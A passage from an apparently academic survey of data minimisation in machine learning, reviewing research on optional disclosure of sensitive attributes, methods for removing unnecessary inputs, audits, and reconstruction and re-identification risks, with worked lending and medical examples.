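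They looked more closely at 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, using a model that predicted who would die. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%. The error fell by 8.1 points for White men, 6.6 for women recorded as neither Black nor White, 3.5 for Black women and 2.0 for White women. It rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 for men recorded as neither Black nor White. Men in this last group could have cut their error by 5.6 points by reporting a different race. The paper's text gives a slightly different range of gains but identifies the same two groups as worse off.

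A hospital could use the generic model for groups whose predictions are less accurate under the personalised one, and it would then have no reason to use their race in the prediction. It could also train a separate model for each group. This helped Black women most. Their error under the personalised model was 55.5%, worse than a coin toss, and a model trained only on their own records cut it by more than 30 points. Separate models improve accuracy but don't reduce disclosure, because the hospital still has to know a patient's race and sex to pick the right model.

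### Showing people what an answer is worth

In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) propose "participatory systems", which show people how much disclosing personal information would improve predictions for people like them and let them decide whether to disclose it.

The choices form a tree, which Joren and colleagues call a reporting interface. Everyone starts at the root, having reported nothing. Each branch is an answer they could give, and each point on the tree has its own model. People who report nothing must get predictions at least as accurate, on average, as those of the generic model. Each further answer must improve average accuracy for the people who give it.

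To build the system, a program trains a pool of models, including the generic one and a separate model for each group with enough records. It assigns the best available model to each point on the tree. It then uses separate data to test whether each answer reliably lowers the error, and removes the questions whose answers don't.

Joren and colleagues describe three systems that let people choose what to disclose. A minimal system lets people report either everything or nothing. A flat system shows every combination of details they could report at once, so a patient could report their age but not their HIV status. A sequential system asks one question at a time and shows the expected gain from answering before each one.

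Whether a system presents the choices all at once or in sequence affects how well people understand what they gain by disclosing. One of the test systems predicted deaths in intensive care from ordinary medical data plus, optionally, HIV status and age group. In the flat version, a patient with HIV who was 30 or over saw a gain of 3.7 points for reporting HIV alone and 16.7 for reporting both facts. The difference, 13 points, understates what this patient would gain by adding their age, because the 3.7 was an average for HIV patients of all ages, but the patient could mistake it for that gain. The sequential version showed the same patient, once they had reported HIV, that adding their age would lower the error by 21.5 points. It did not request the age of patients with HIV who were under 30, because the answer would not have helped them.

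The table compares two of the participatory systems with a personalised model that requires every attribute. The errors were measured on patients outside the training data, so the sleep-apnoea figures differ from those in the earlier table. "Data requested" is the average share of the group attributes that people were asked to report.

| Clinical data | Patients | Error, all attributes required | Error, minimal system | Data requested, minimal | Error, sequential system | Data requested, sequential |
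|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 29.1% | 28.9% | 33% | 24.3% | 58% |
| Cardiac, eICU database | 1,341 | 21.4% | 21.6% | 25% | 10.2% | 83% |
| Cardiac, MIMIC database | 5,289 | 19.4% | 19.2% | 25% | 15.7% | 92% |
| Intensive-care deaths | 7,797 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 75% | 11.1% | 75% |
| Colon cancer | 29,211 | 37.0% | 37.0% | 17% | 36.1% | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 120,641 | 19.6% | 19.5% | 0% | 18.9% | 58% |

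The sequential system had a lower error than the compulsory model in all six cases, and sometimes a much lower one, but most of that improvement came from the larger pool of models rather than from the freedom to decline. The minimal system shows the effect of choice more clearly because it uses only the personalised model and its generic counterpart. Its error was almost the same as the compulsory model's, and it requested between 0% and 75% of the data. This result is the more striking one for data minimisation, because hospitals using the compulsory version would have collected most of these attributes with almost no gain in accuracy.

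Joren and colleagues assumed in their experiments that people would report any fact that improved the predictions about them at all, and no patient made a choice. The assumption is plausible for age but less so for HIV status. In their model of disclosure, a person weighs the benefit of answering against the drawbacks, which can differ from person to person. This is an advantage over the break-even calculation for the lender's form, which set one average price for everybody. Joren and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether real patients could use the figures to choose well.

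The promises also depend on the quality of the data behind them. In one of the cardiac datasets, one group still had a significantly higher error under the sequential system than under the generic model. Building the system also requires some people to disclose everything first. Researchers needed the ages of young patients with HIV to find out that these patients gain nothing from giving their age. Once the system is running, it collects answers mainly from people who expect to benefit, so developers who retrain it on those answers may have too little data about everyone else.

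### When a blank answer counts against someone

Suppose now that the lender refuses only applicants who score above 14%. Anyone who leaves the question blank scores 13% and gets a loan, but the 20 separated applicants disclose their separation anyway because a lower score brings a lower interest rate. A year later, the lender retrains its model on the results. Of the 80 borrowers who left the question blank, 12 (15%) have defaulted. The new model therefore gives similar applicants who leave it blank a score of 15%, and the lender refuses them all, including the 85% who would have repaid.

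A lender can unintentionally penalise applicants who leave a question blank, because a training program treats a blank like any other value and will use it if it predicts default. Applicants with a good answer then have to give it to avoid the penalty. This makes a blank an even stronger sign of risk, so the question is no longer optional in practice.

In *I Prefer Not To Say*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) study this problem using the example of a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. People who use such an app tend to exercise more, so the insurer can guess that a customer who declines it is less fit. The insurer would then be using health information that the customer chose to withhold.

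Their remedy is a rule called Protected User Consent. When someone shares the optional fact, the model may use it. When someone withholds it, the model must give the best estimate for everyone with the same compulsory answers, whether or not those people shared the optional one. With *b* for the compulsory answers, *z* for the optional one and *Y* for the outcome, such as the cost of treatment, the prediction is:

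*if shared: the average of Y among people with answers b who shared z*

*if withheld: the average of Y among all people with answers b*

A developer can achieve this by changing the training data. In the paper's illustration, three customers live in the same state and have the same basic plan. Two shared their fitness scores and cost $3,000 and $5,000 to treat. The third withheld the score and cost $64,000. An ordinary model would predict $64,000 for anyone who withheld a score. To prevent this, the developer adds a copy of each sharer's record with the fitness score deleted. The training data then contain three records without a score, with an average cost of $24,000, and the model predicts that amount for anyone who declines to share.

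Leemann and colleagues tested the method on eight real datasets. In one, about criminal defendants, the optional fact was the number of past offences. Among people who withheld it, an ordinary model gave 33% a favourable prediction, while the corrected model and a model that never used the fact each gave 51%. In another dataset, the ordinary model's income predictions for people who withheld a fact were almost 19% lower than those of a model that never used it. In six of the datasets, including these two, the researchers simulated who would withhold the fact and made this depend on its value. The experiments show how a model can penalise people who withhold a fact, but not how large the penalty is in practice.

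The protection reduces accuracy somewhat, because withholding a fact is often informative. When the researchers assumed that people would share a fact only if it helped them, the corrected models kept between about a tenth and a half of the improvement that an unrestricted model achieved.

Letting people choose what to disclose can also cost money. If the insurer in the illustration charges each customer their predicted cost, it collects $3,000, $5,000 and $24,000, a total of $32,000, and pays out $72,000. Before it offered the app, it would have charged all three $24,000 and broken even. It has given the healthy customers a discount without charging the third customer more, so it has to recover $40,000 elsewhere. If it raises everyone's prices to do so, people who value their privacy will pay part of the shortfall.

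Guessing the missing answer is a poor alternative. An organisation could infer the answer from similar people who did disclose it, then run the personalised model as usual. In five of the six datasets Joren and colleagues tested, this left at least one group significantly worse off than under the generic model. A wrong guess gives someone predictions meant for another group, and even a correct guess can hurt, because some groups do better under the generic model. Guessing also makes declining pointless, since the organisation still uses its own estimate of the fact.

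### Gains too small to verify

An organisation that promises a benefit to everyone who answers must know that the benefit exists. Each extra attribute makes this harder by splitting people into smaller groups. With *k* yes-or-no attributes there are 2 to the power *k* groups, so ten attributes produce 1,024.

In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues judge a personalised model by its gain for the group that benefits least. If that gain is positive, every group benefits. They calculate how often even the best possible test would be wrong about whether it is positive. With 19 or more yes-or-no attributes, no test could reliably confirm that every group gains, even with data on all eight billion people in the world.

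Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, lowered that number to 17 and extended the analysis to groups of unequal size and to models that predict quantities. For a yes-or-no prediction with *d* groups of *m* people each, and a required gain of *ε* for every group, the chance that a test is wrong is at least:

*½ × (1 − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) ÷ (2√d))*

This figure is the average of two risks: that the test confirms a gain when at least one group has none, and that it misses a gain that all groups have. With 100 people, one attribute and a required gain of one percentage point, *m* is 50, *d* is 2 and *ε* is 0.01, which gives a minimum of about 49%, close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss. With 10,000 people, the minimum is still about 36%. A larger gain is easier to detect, so requiring ten points instead of one lowers the minimum for 100 people to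 about 36%.

The formula describes the most difficult cases, and it concerns a claim about every group at once. An organisation can often measure the gain for one large group quite well, but the groups that most need protection from a bad model are often small, as Black women were in the kidney data.

Cornelis and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay more than three days, using data on 13,337 patients. Adding race and age group lowered the overall error by about 0.3 percentage points, but raised it by 2.2 points among the 696 patients aged 18 to 45 who were not White. The researchers had set the minimum worthwhile gain at 0.2 points. Any test for a gain that small would be wrong more than 40% of the time, so they could not determine whether the attributes helped every group. They think a hospital in this position would probably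 keep the generic model. This fits the GDPR's burden of proof, since a controller that can't show a benefit has a weak case for asking for the data.

They also point out that a person might gain something besides accuracy. For example, knowing that another bank has already approved an applicant could make a lender's predictions easier to explain without changing them. Extra facts can also make explanations less clear. A test that measures only error rates will miss both effects.

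### People who do not want an accurate prediction

All of this assumes that people want the model to be right about them. Suriyakumar et al. and Joren et al. both acknowledge exceptions. For instance, a patient hoping for an organ transplant may prefer a score that overstates how ill they are.

Fraud detection is a harder case. A welfare recipient who has hidden some income gains if the city's model misses them. An honest recipient wants a low score and doesn't benefit from a model that is better at catching other people. A model can even meet the rationality condition while making honest people worse off. Suppose a city's generic model makes 100 errors in a group of 1,000 recipients, missing 60 who broke the rules and wrongly flagging 40 who did not. With an extra variable, it misses only 20 but wrongly flags 60. The total falls to 80 errors, which counts as a gain for the group, but 20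 more honest people are exposed to an investigation.

The city could apply the conditions to false positives alone, which would be closer to what honest recipients care about. But if it ranks recipients as Rotterdam did, those who volunteer a fact that lowers their scores push others up the list. Someone who declined to answer could then be investigated even though their own score had not changed. A guarantee about the accuracy of each person's own prediction does not prevent this.

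Voluntary disclosure therefore suits decisions in which one person's benefit doesn't come at another's expense, such as a diagnosis. It is much less suited to choosing whom to investigate.

### Saying no to someone with power over you

People may also be afraid to decline, especially if they depend on the organisation, as welfare recipients in Rotterdam did.

Campaigners in Austria raised this problem over an algorithm that the public employment service, the AMS, developed to classify jobseekers by their prospects of finding work. They wanted the AMS to scrap the system. They also demanded that the AMS make participation voluntary, with consent before any classification and a right to withdraw it later and have the results deleted. Refusing was to bring no disadvantage, and the classification was to have no bearing on who received funding. (A later section covers the litigation over the system.)

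These demands go further than what a participatory system promises, which covers only the accuracy of the prediction. A jobseeker who wants a training course may worry less about accuracy than about annoying the counsellor who can approve it. According to the campaigners, counselling sessions usually lasted only 15 minutes, and counsellors were under great pressure not to contradict the computer. In those conditions, a jobseeker's agreement to take part is weak evidence that they wanted to. The AMS could make refusal safer by hiding from counsellors which jobseekers had refused, but jobseekers would have to trust it to do so.

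Consent also depends on what people know. A group-level gain is an average, so disclosure that helps most people in a group can still hurt some of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating their conditions as a "rubber stamp" for consent. They recommend also telling people how much disclosure would change their own prediction and how well the test data represented people like them.

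The objection from predictive privacy also remains, because even a free and well-informed choice covers only the person who makes it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that representative assemblies negotiate with organisations on behalf of everyone affected, which is related to the forms of consultation discussed in a later section.

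## How much accuracy the extra data adds

The four positions differ first on the factual question of how much worse a model predicts without the sensitive variable. If it predicts almost as well, the lender has little reason to collect the variable, use it in decisions or offer applicants a choice about it. In the clinical studies described earlier, adding race changed the advice for only a few patients. Other researchers have asked how many of the questions on a form a model could do without.

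### Many variables against a few

The Fragile Families Challenge, a well-known comparison that the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, suggested that long lists of variables add little accuracy. Its 160 teams received data on about 4,200 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction. Even the best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

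In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a model that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Dressel and Farid noted that COMPAS has up to 137 inputs, but its maker replied that the risk score uses only six of them and that the rest help assess a defendant's needs.

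Both outcomes are hard to predict from any information now available, so it isn't surprising that extra variables added little. Extra data can help more when the outcome is a disease that shows up in a blood test. A model with few variables can still use sensitive ones, since one of the four in the simple Fragile Families model was the mother's race or ethnicity.

According to *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on auditing algorithms, organisations still often deploy models with many predictors when the few strongest would do about as well.

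### Setting a tolerance

Before anyone can say that a model works "about as well" without a variable, they have to decide how much accuracy it may lose. This allowance is the accuracy tolerance. The necessary data are then the smallest set of inputs, *S*, that keeps the model within it:

*accuracy with all inputs − accuracy with S ≤ tolerance*

In the earlier lending example, the lender wrongly refused 6% of applicants without the question about separation and 5.4% with it. That difference of 0.6 percentage points makes the question necessary if the tolerance is half a point, but not if it is one point.

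*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a tolerance for the average loss from a tolerance for each user's loss. A lender makes only one decision per applicant, so its nearest equivalent to the per-user tolerance is a tolerance for each group. Among recently separated applicants, leaving out the question raised wrong refusals from 6% to 12%. The question would therefore be necessary under a one-point tolerance for each group, although it is not under a one-point tolerance for the average.

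### Coarser answers

Even if a lender needs a variable, it may not need the exact answer. An age band might do as well as a date of birth. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, describe a method that makes a model's inputs coarser, or drops them, until accuracy falls to a set limit. It works as follows:

1. Run the existing model on a set of records and note each prediction.
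2. Train a decision tree to copy those predictions. The tree sorts people with simple questions, such as whether they are under 30, until everyone in the same final group has the same prediction.
3. Turn the tree's questions into answer ranges. If the tree divides people by age only at 30 and 50, three age bands are enough. If it never uses a variable, the form can omit it.
4. Replace the answers of everyone in a final group with those of one typical member, run the original model again and count how many predictions stay the same.
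5. If accuracy is above the limit, remove the lowest level of the tree, which merges some of the ranges. If it is below the limit, go back to exact answers for one variable. Then repeat step 4, until accuracy reaches the limit.

In step 5, the program chooses the variable by comparing how much detail each coarsening hides with how much accuracy the exact answers would restore. It measures hidden detail as the width of a range divided by the width of the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 90 years, a ten-year age band scores about 0.11.

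One test used a survey in which people rated how happy their marriage was, and a model with seven inputs. Without changing any predictions, the method could drop marital status and reduce a question about general happiness to two answers. When Goldsteen and colleagues allowed 2% of predictions to change, it could also reduce race to two categories and work status to five, but age still had to be split into 54 ranges. The average score for how much detail was hidden rose only from 0.17 to 0.19.

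These savings are modest. Marital status was probably redundant because nearly everyone who rates their marriage is married. The method left unchanged a question about X-rated films, perhaps the most embarrassing on the form. It treated all variables as equally sensitive, though Goldsteen and colleagues suggest that a developer could give sensitive ones more weight.

The method also measures success by agreement with the old model, not by whether the predictions are correct. If Rotterdam had applied it to its fraud model, the city would have used fewer variables and still selected mostly the same people.

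Later researchers have improved on this approach. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) reports a method that ran 100 times faster than an earlier one for the same task and balanced accuracy and privacy better. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) describes how to edit a trained model so that it stops using inputs it does not need. This matters because a model may rely on unimportant variables as shortcuts, and its developers often don't know which variables it needs.

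### Asking one item at a time

*Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) proposes asking each person only for items that could still change the prediction, rather than giving everyone the same shorter form.

In an invented example, a lender approves anyone with at least 50 points. It already knows each applicant's payment history, which is worth 0 to 60 points. Income can add up to 30 points, and a recent separation adds 10 because it may explain missed payments. The lender asks about income first and stops as soon as the remaining answers can't affect the decision.

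| Applicant | Payment history | Income | Separation | Possible totals when the lender stops | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 55 | Not asked | Not asked | 55 to 95 | Approved |
| Ben | 5 | Not asked | Not asked | 5 to 45 | Refused |
| Chloe | 30 | 25 | Not asked | 55 to 65 | Approved |
| David | 30 | 15 | 10 | 55 | Approved |
| Elif | 30 | 5 | Not asked | 35 to 45 | Refused |

With an ordinary form, the five applicants would give ten answers. Here they give four, and only David has to mention a separation. Every decision is the same either way. The order of the questions matters, because if the lender asked about separation first, Chloe, David and Elif would each have to answer both questions, which makes six answers.

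Tran and Fioretto's program chooses the order of questions for each person. It uses past records to estimate how the person is likely to answer the remaining questions, given their answers so far. It then selects the question whose answer should leave the least doubt about the decision.

For a model that adds up weighted inputs, it is easy to check when to stop. If every input is on a scale from −1 to 1, then:

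*lowest possible score = score from known inputs − sum of the sizes of the remaining weights*

*highest possible score = score from known inputs + sum of the sizes of the remaining weights*

When both scores are on the same side of the threshold, no further answer can change the decision. Neural networks have no equally quick and exact check, so the program tries a sample of plausible answers instead. A developer can also let the program stop early, once the chance that further answers would change the decision is below, say, 10%.

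With a simple model and a public credit dataset, many people had to reveal none of their sensitive items, and most had to reveal no more than two. With neural networks, people revealed less than half of their sensitive items, and in the best case only about 10%, with almost the same accuracy. If a 10% risk of error was acceptable, the share fell to about 5%.

In the main experiments, Tran and Fioretto picked between two and five variables at random and labelled them sensitive. The program already had all the others, so the 10% is a share of the few withheld variables, not of all the data the model uses about a person. It shows that the last few questions on a form often make no difference to the prediction, which is useful to a lender deciding whether to ask them.

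Item-by-item questioning also spreads the loss of privacy unevenly. Amira and Ben reveal nothing because their cases are clear, while David has to reveal everything because he is close to the threshold. Some unfairness of this kind is hard to avoid. *Tools for responsible decision-making in machine learning* (Rastegarpanah, 2021) proves that a model that always makes the best possible prediction cannot, in general, meet three conditions at once: use only the variables that improve each person's prediction, use the same variables for everyone, and be equally accurate for everyone. The conditions conflicted in all 18 public datasets that Rastegarpanah checked.

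### Film ratings

Recommendation systems are convenient for studying data minimisation because they hold a long history for each user, and researchers can delete parts of it. Biega and colleagues used data from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. They gave the system all the ratings from 70% of these people. For the rest, they gave it only a few ratings and used it to predict others they had set aside.

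The table shows the typical error, in stars, for ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5. The neighbour method predicts a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Matrix factorisation describes each person and each film with 30 numbers and predicts a high rating when the two sets match. The researchers chose the visible ratings at random.

| Ratings visible per person | Share of ratings withheld | Error, neighbour method | Error, matrix factorisation |
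|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| All | 0% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Withholding about four-fifths of the ratings increased the error by only 0.05 or 0.01 stars. But film ratings do not vary much. In this system, 61% of them were 3, 3.5 or 4, so even a crude guess is seldom far off. With matrix factorisation, the ranking of the top ten films was as good with one rating per person as with all of them, which suggests that the system was mostly recommending films that nearly everyone likes.

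The average loss was small, but some users had large losses. Biega and colleagues tried to explain these losses with six characteristics, including how many films a person had rated and how similar they were to other users. For the neighbour method, the six together explained at most about 10% of the variation, so a company using this method would struggle to predict which users it would harm by collecting less data.

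Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, set the tolerance separately for each user. Their program deletes items from a person's history as long as the recommendations stay good enough. They tested several versions with two recommendation models, EASE and ItemKNN. The table gives the smallest share of the data that any version had to keep.

| Model | Dataset | Data kept if quality may fall by 2% | Data kept if quality may not fall |
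|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Netflix | 49% | 98.5% |
| EASE | MovieLens | 61% | 98.7% |
| EASE | Million Song | 67% | 97.8% |
| ItemKNN | Netflix | 27% | 92.5% |
| ItemKNN | MovieLens | 16% | 99.9% |
| ItemKNN | Million Song | 49% | 88.2% |

If a 2% loss of accuracy was acceptable, between a third and five-sixths of the data was unnecessary, but nearly all of it was needed to avoid any loss. Whether data minimisation looks easy or almost impossible therefore depends on how much loss is acceptable, which the GDPR does not specify.

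The results also support Biega and Finck's point that how much data a company needs depends on its model. With the 2% tolerance, ItemKNN needed about a quarter of each Netflix history and EASE needed about half. But EASE produced much better rankings, with a quality score of 0.375 using half of each history, compared with 0.324 for ItemKNN using full histories.

Leysen and colleagues expect a company to settle on a model before it starts minimising data. They find it unclear how to choose the tolerance and the quality measure, although these choices "effectively define what data is deemed 'necessary'".

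The program could delete a larger share of long histories than of short ones, but the share also varied widely among users with histories of similar length. Leysen and colleagues suspect that people with unusual or changing tastes need more data.

### When more records stop helping

A developer also has to decide how many people to collect data from. In an invented example, a lender's model has an error rate of 12% after training on 1,000 records, 10% after 2,000, 9.5% after 4,000 and 9.4% after 8,000. The last 4,000 people's data lowers the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so it would help the lender to know the size of this gain before collecting that data.

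A common way to predict the error with more data is to fit a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. The lender's error fell from 12% with 1,000 records to 10% with 2,000, a cut of one-sixth. The power law therefore predicts 8.3% for 4,000 records and 6.9% for 8,000, so the lender keeps collecting data.

*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) avoids much of this overestimate by fitting three power laws in a row. The first covers the early phase, when the model has too little data to be useful, the second covers steady improvement, and the third covers the phase when more data hardly help. The paper's program collects a small batch of data, updates the curve and repeats until the expected gain from one more item falls below a threshold.

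In a test on ratings of local businesses, using one threshold, a program that already knew the true curve would have stopped after collecting 41% of the available ratings. The new method stopped at 42%, while a method using the ordinary power law stopped at 61%, collecting about 50% more ratings than it should have. Results were less reliable for smaller datasets.

For about a fifth of users, more data made the predictions worse. Some programs tried to save data by always requesting the most informative item next, but they took most of their data from a few people. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore recommend choosing items at random.

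These tests used only ratings, which are about equally sensitive. The method helps a developer decide how much data to collect, not which variables. A lender training a model could use it to limit how many applicants have to answer the question about separation.

### Auditing a closed model

Regulators usually can't see how a company's model works. Rastegarpanah developed a test that only requires them to submit cases and look at the results, which *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* also presents. The auditor takes a set of real records and gives everyone the same value for one input, for example a working week of 40 hours. If hardly any outputs change, the model did not need to know people's actual hours. The auditor repeats this for every input and every possible value, and then calculates:

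*level of data minimisation = lowest share of outputs that changed in any of these trials*

Rastegarpanah built three models from public data and found levels between 2% and 6%. For a model that predicted income from census records, the complete test took about 14 million queries. A program that focused on the inputs that seemed least necessary reached the same result with less than 5% of that number. Rastegarpanah also built a system that collected an extra variable but did not use it, and the test detected this every time.

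Because the test changes one input at a time, it can give misleading results when inputs overlap. Suppose a lender asks for income on the form and again on a payslip, and approves anyone for whom either figure is above €2,000. If the two figures always match, the auditor can set either one to zero without changing any decision, so both look unnecessary even though the lender needs one of them. A dishonest lender could also make useless inputs look necessary. If its model adds one useless figure and subtracts an identical one, the two cancel out, but changing only one alters the results.

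The test also doesn't show whether an input is useful. If a model bases its decisions partly on shoe size, setting everyone's shoe size to the same value will change some outputs, so shoe size will pass the test even if using it makes the decisions worse.

### Rare cases and rival sets

A strict limit on the average effect can still allow serious harm to a small group. If the limit allows 2% of decisions on 10,000 applicants to change, all 200 changes could affect the 1,000 applicants who have recently separated.

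Overall accuracy can also look high when a model has no information about the people it assesses. In Goldsteen and colleagues' tests, such a model still matched at least a third of the original predictions, and in some cases 80%, because it could always predict the most common outcome. Likewise, if 95% of borrowers repay, a lender that approves everyone is right 95% of the time.

Early stopping causes the same problem in item-by-item questioning. David has 45 points after answering the question about income. If only 8% of applicants with his answers have recently separated, a program that accepts a 10% risk of error will stop and refuse them all, including David, who would have got the loan after one more question. The lender could avoid this by offering the remaining questions to anyone it is about to refuse.

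Several small sets of variables may also work equally well. Suppose the lender can predict default just as accurately from income, rent and missed payments as from postcode, age and sick leave. Both sets have three variables, so the lender can't choose between them on accuracy or size. Whether it needs sick leave data depends on which set it chooses. It therefore has to compare how sensitive the sets are, which most of these methods don't do.

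*Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) measures both privacy and detection accuracy for surveillance video. The researchers blur the images, remove the background or skip frames, and then run two models on what is left. One looks for unusual events, and the other tries to infer private facts such as gender or skin tone. They discard any setting if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This produces a shortlist, but someone still has to decide how much detection accuracy to give up for how much privacy. Fewer inputs do not guarantee more privacy, as the next section explains.

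### Collecting data to learn that it was unnecessary

Most of these methods need the data they are supposed to make unnecessary. Goldsteen and colleagues start with a working model and a set of detailed records. Tran and Fioretto's program needs complete past records to choose its questions. Biega and colleagues gave their system the full ratings of most users. Leysen and colleagues' program starts with each Netflix user's complete history and runs the EASE model an average of about 6,300 times before it can discard half of that history. Such methods reduce the data a company keeps and uses, but only after the company has collected it.

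*SoK* separates techniques that reduce data before they leave a person's device from those that do so afterwards. Federated learning, an example of the first kind, trains a shared model on people's own phones or computers, so the organisation never receives their full records. However, it covers only training, and the organisation still needs data from each new person to make a prediction.

A pilot could limit the problem to a small number of people. The lender could pay 2,000 volunteers to answer every question, store their answers apart from its other records, and compare a model that uses the question about separation with one that doesn't. If the question is useless, no later applicant has to answer it.

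The pilot has to be large enough to detect a benefit to a small group. If a tenth of 2,000 volunteers have recently separated, the group will have 200 people. With the error rates from the earlier example, the lender would wrongly refuse 24 of them without the question and 12 with it, a difference just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A pilot with 500 volunteers would include only 50 such people, and the difference between six wrong refusals and three could easily be due to chance.

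The lender would also have to lend to some volunteers whom its model would refuse, since otherwise it couldn't find out whether they would have repaid. It would then have to wait, perhaps for years, to see who defaults. People with the most to hide may not volunteer. For example, someone who has left a violent partner might not, although the question may matter most to people in that position.

A lender could avoid the wait by using existing data. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest starting with historical or purchased data, or with data from another market. A lender might already have notes from borrowers who explained their missed payments. But those borrowers may differ from today's applicants. The lender also collected the notes for another purpose, so it would first have to check whether the law allows this use. In Shanmugam and colleagues' tests, programs that picked the most informative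 items worked less well if the starting data covered only some users or only some items. If a lender has never recorded separations, it can't use its old files to find out whether doing so would make its predictions more accurate.

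## Whether removing a variable protects people

Suppose the lender drops the question about separation from its form after finding that its model works about as well without it. Applicants no longer have to answer, and nobody can steal their answers. But the lender still knows their addresses, household sizes and bank transactions, and a separation usually changes all three. If someone can infer the missing answer from the remaining data (researchers call this reconstruction), dropping the question protects applicants less than it seems to.

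### How a removed answer comes back

In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 borrowers, 100 of whom have recently separated. It deletes the borrowers' answers about separation but keeps a record of who moved house and who closed a joint account in the past year.

| Remaining data | Recently separated | Not separated | Share who separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved and closed a joint account | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |
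| Did one of the two | 20 | 190 | 9.5% |
| Did neither | 10 | 700 | 1.4% |

Someone who steals the file and knows these proportions, perhaps from a survey, can pick out the 80 borrowers in the top row and be right in 70 cases. Picking 80 borrowers at random would be right in only about eight.

Medical researchers use the same technique to fill gaps in patient records with likely values. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) points out that only the intent differs, so any better method for filling gaps is also a better method of attack.

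A variable may be unnecessary because it is unrelated to the outcome or because other variables contain the same information. This distinction complicates the search for unnecessary variables described in the previous section. Deleting an unrelated variable can protect people well. If other variables duplicate the information, deleting one has little effect on accuracy but may also hide very little, because the information remains in the data.

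### Deleting most of a bank's data

In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are safer once an organisation has cut its data to a minimum. Their program could delete individual cells from a table with a row for each person and a column for each variable, so it could remove one customer's age and another's occupation. It looked for the fewest cells that kept the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, within a set tolerance of the loss with all the cells. The researchers calculated both losses on the complete data.

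Even a small table has too many combinations of cells to try them all, so they compared six shortcuts. The three simple ones deleted whole variables, all of a person's data, or random cells. The other three estimated which cells mattered. One of these, an evolutionary algorithm, started with random patterns of deletions and trained a model on each. It kept the best patterns, combined and slightly altered them, and repeated the process.

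The evolutionary algorithm worked best on data about 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. Accuracy fell by 2% when it kept 18.75% of the cells, and by 5% when it kept 6.25%. However, it deleted cells only from the training records, and the model made its predictions from complete records. The bank could therefore train its model on far less data, but the experiment doesn't show that it could ask new customers fewer questions.

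Many different selections of cells also reached the minimum. The researchers ran the algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the cells each time, and no two runs shared more than 25.5% of their kept cells. Two random selections of that size would share about 25%. As with the alternative sets of variables in the previous section, some selections may reveal more than others.

### Attacking what is left

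Ganesh and colleagues then imagined that a thief had stolen the reduced table, and measured two risks.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker fills each empty cell with its expected value given the person's other data, using averages and correlations from a separate set of people. A completed record scores 1 if it matches the original exactly and closer to 0 the more it differs. The reconstruction risk is the average score.

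Re-identification means working out which record belongs to whom. In this measure, the attacker has people's details from another source and ranks the stolen records by how well they match each person. Each person's score is 1 divided by the rank of the right record, and the risk is the average score. If the right records for four people rank first, first, second and fourth, the risk is (1 + 1 + ½ + ¼) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. An ex-partner who knows someone's date of birth and old address might use these details to find that person's record in a file without names, then read the rest of it.

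Neither risk fell reliably as data was removed. In a second dataset, made up of images of handwritten digits with each pixel as a variable, re-identification risk stayed close to 1 for most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. It fell further in the bank data, but not in proportion to the amount deleted. Removing whole variables, as a shorter form does, did little to reduce re-identification risk in any dataset, because a few remaining variables could still single people out. Removing people's entire records worked better, because an attacker can't find someone who is no longer in the file.

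Reconstruction risk also remained substantial in the smallest tables. The two risks did not always increase together. The digit images varied more than the bank records, which made them easier to tell apart but harder to reconstruct.

The experiment may overstate the real danger. The researchers gave the re-identification attacker everyone's complete original record, which few thieves would have. A reconstruction attacker gets some credit for guessing typical values, even without stolen data. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) recommends reporting how much an attack improves on such a baseline, and checking sensitive variables separately. An attacker who gets nine harmless facts wrong but someone's HIV status right may have a poor average score and still do serious harm.

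The results show that the number of deleted cells is a poor measure of safety. *SoK*, the survey of data minimisation, likewise calls the number of sensitive variables a naive measure because it ignores the correlations between them.

### Choosing deletions that protect privacy

Ganesh and colleagues improved the results by making the program consider privacy when it chose what to delete. They gave each variable a privacy score from 0 to 1, with low scores for variables that were riskier to keep, and calculated:

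*priority for keeping a cell = the original program's choice (1 to keep, 0 to delete) + β × privacy score*

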